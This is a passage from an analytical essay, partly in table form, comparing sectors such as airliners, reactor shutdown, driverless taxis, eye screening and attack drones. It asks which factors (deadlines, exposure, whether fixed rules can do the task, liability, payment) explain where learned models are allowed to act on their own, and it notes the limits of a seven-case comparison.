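| Airliner flight control | Seconds to minutes | No | Fast, but disasters are rare | Far too small | At times | Crew is aboard | Rarely | None in the most critical functions |
| Reactor shutdown | Seconds | No | Few real emergencies | Small | Some | Staff are on site | Rarely | None; fixed logic acts |
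| Attack drones | Seconds | No | Patchy | Soon out of date | Yes | Frequent, from jamming | Yes | Final approach, sometimes choice of target |

How quickly a system must respond is a poor predictor of what a learned model is allowed to do in it. Driverless taxis and nuclear reactors both need a response within seconds, but a learned model drives the taxi, while fixed logic shuts down the reactor. A short deadline does predict how people supervise the system, because it leaves no time to ask for their approval first.

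Whether mistakes can be undone also doesn't explain why sectors differ, since taxis and airliners can both kill people. Staff shortages create demand for automation but don't guarantee its adoption. Retinal Physician reports 233,000 ophthalmologists for 589 million people with diabetes, or one for about every 2,500, yet autonomous screening is still uncommon.

Exposure better explains the differences between sectors, because taxi fleets can drive enough to measure injury rates, while airlines cannot fly enough to measure rates of catastrophe. This supports the technical explanation for civilian uses, but that explanation does not work for drones. Armies use drones even though jamming and changing tactics make their error rates unknowable, perhaps because losing a battle seems worse than the errors.

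The table omits another strong predictor, which is whether fixed rules can perform the task. Engineers can write a rule for shutting down an overheating reactor, so they have little reason to accept a learned model's errors there. Nobody has written adequate rules for recognising a pedestrian or a tumour. A learned model is most likely to act alone where fixed rules are inadequate and either its reliability is measurable or no person can intervene. Liability and payment seem to matter more for how quickly and widely organisations then use it, as eye screening and Sedasys show.

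Several other patterns would also fit the seven rows. Even if each of the seven factors had only two values, they could combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and the table contains only seven cases, chosen with the outcomes already known. The factors are also correlated. Reactor shutdown, for example, combines rare emergencies, strict licensing and a workable fixed rule, so we cannot tell from its history which of these keeps learned models out.

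Comparisons within one sector would separate the causes better. If insurers began paying separately for automated sedation in some American states but not others, a difference in use between similar hospitals in the two groups of states would be much stronger evidence about the effect of payment than any comparison of hospitals with reactors.
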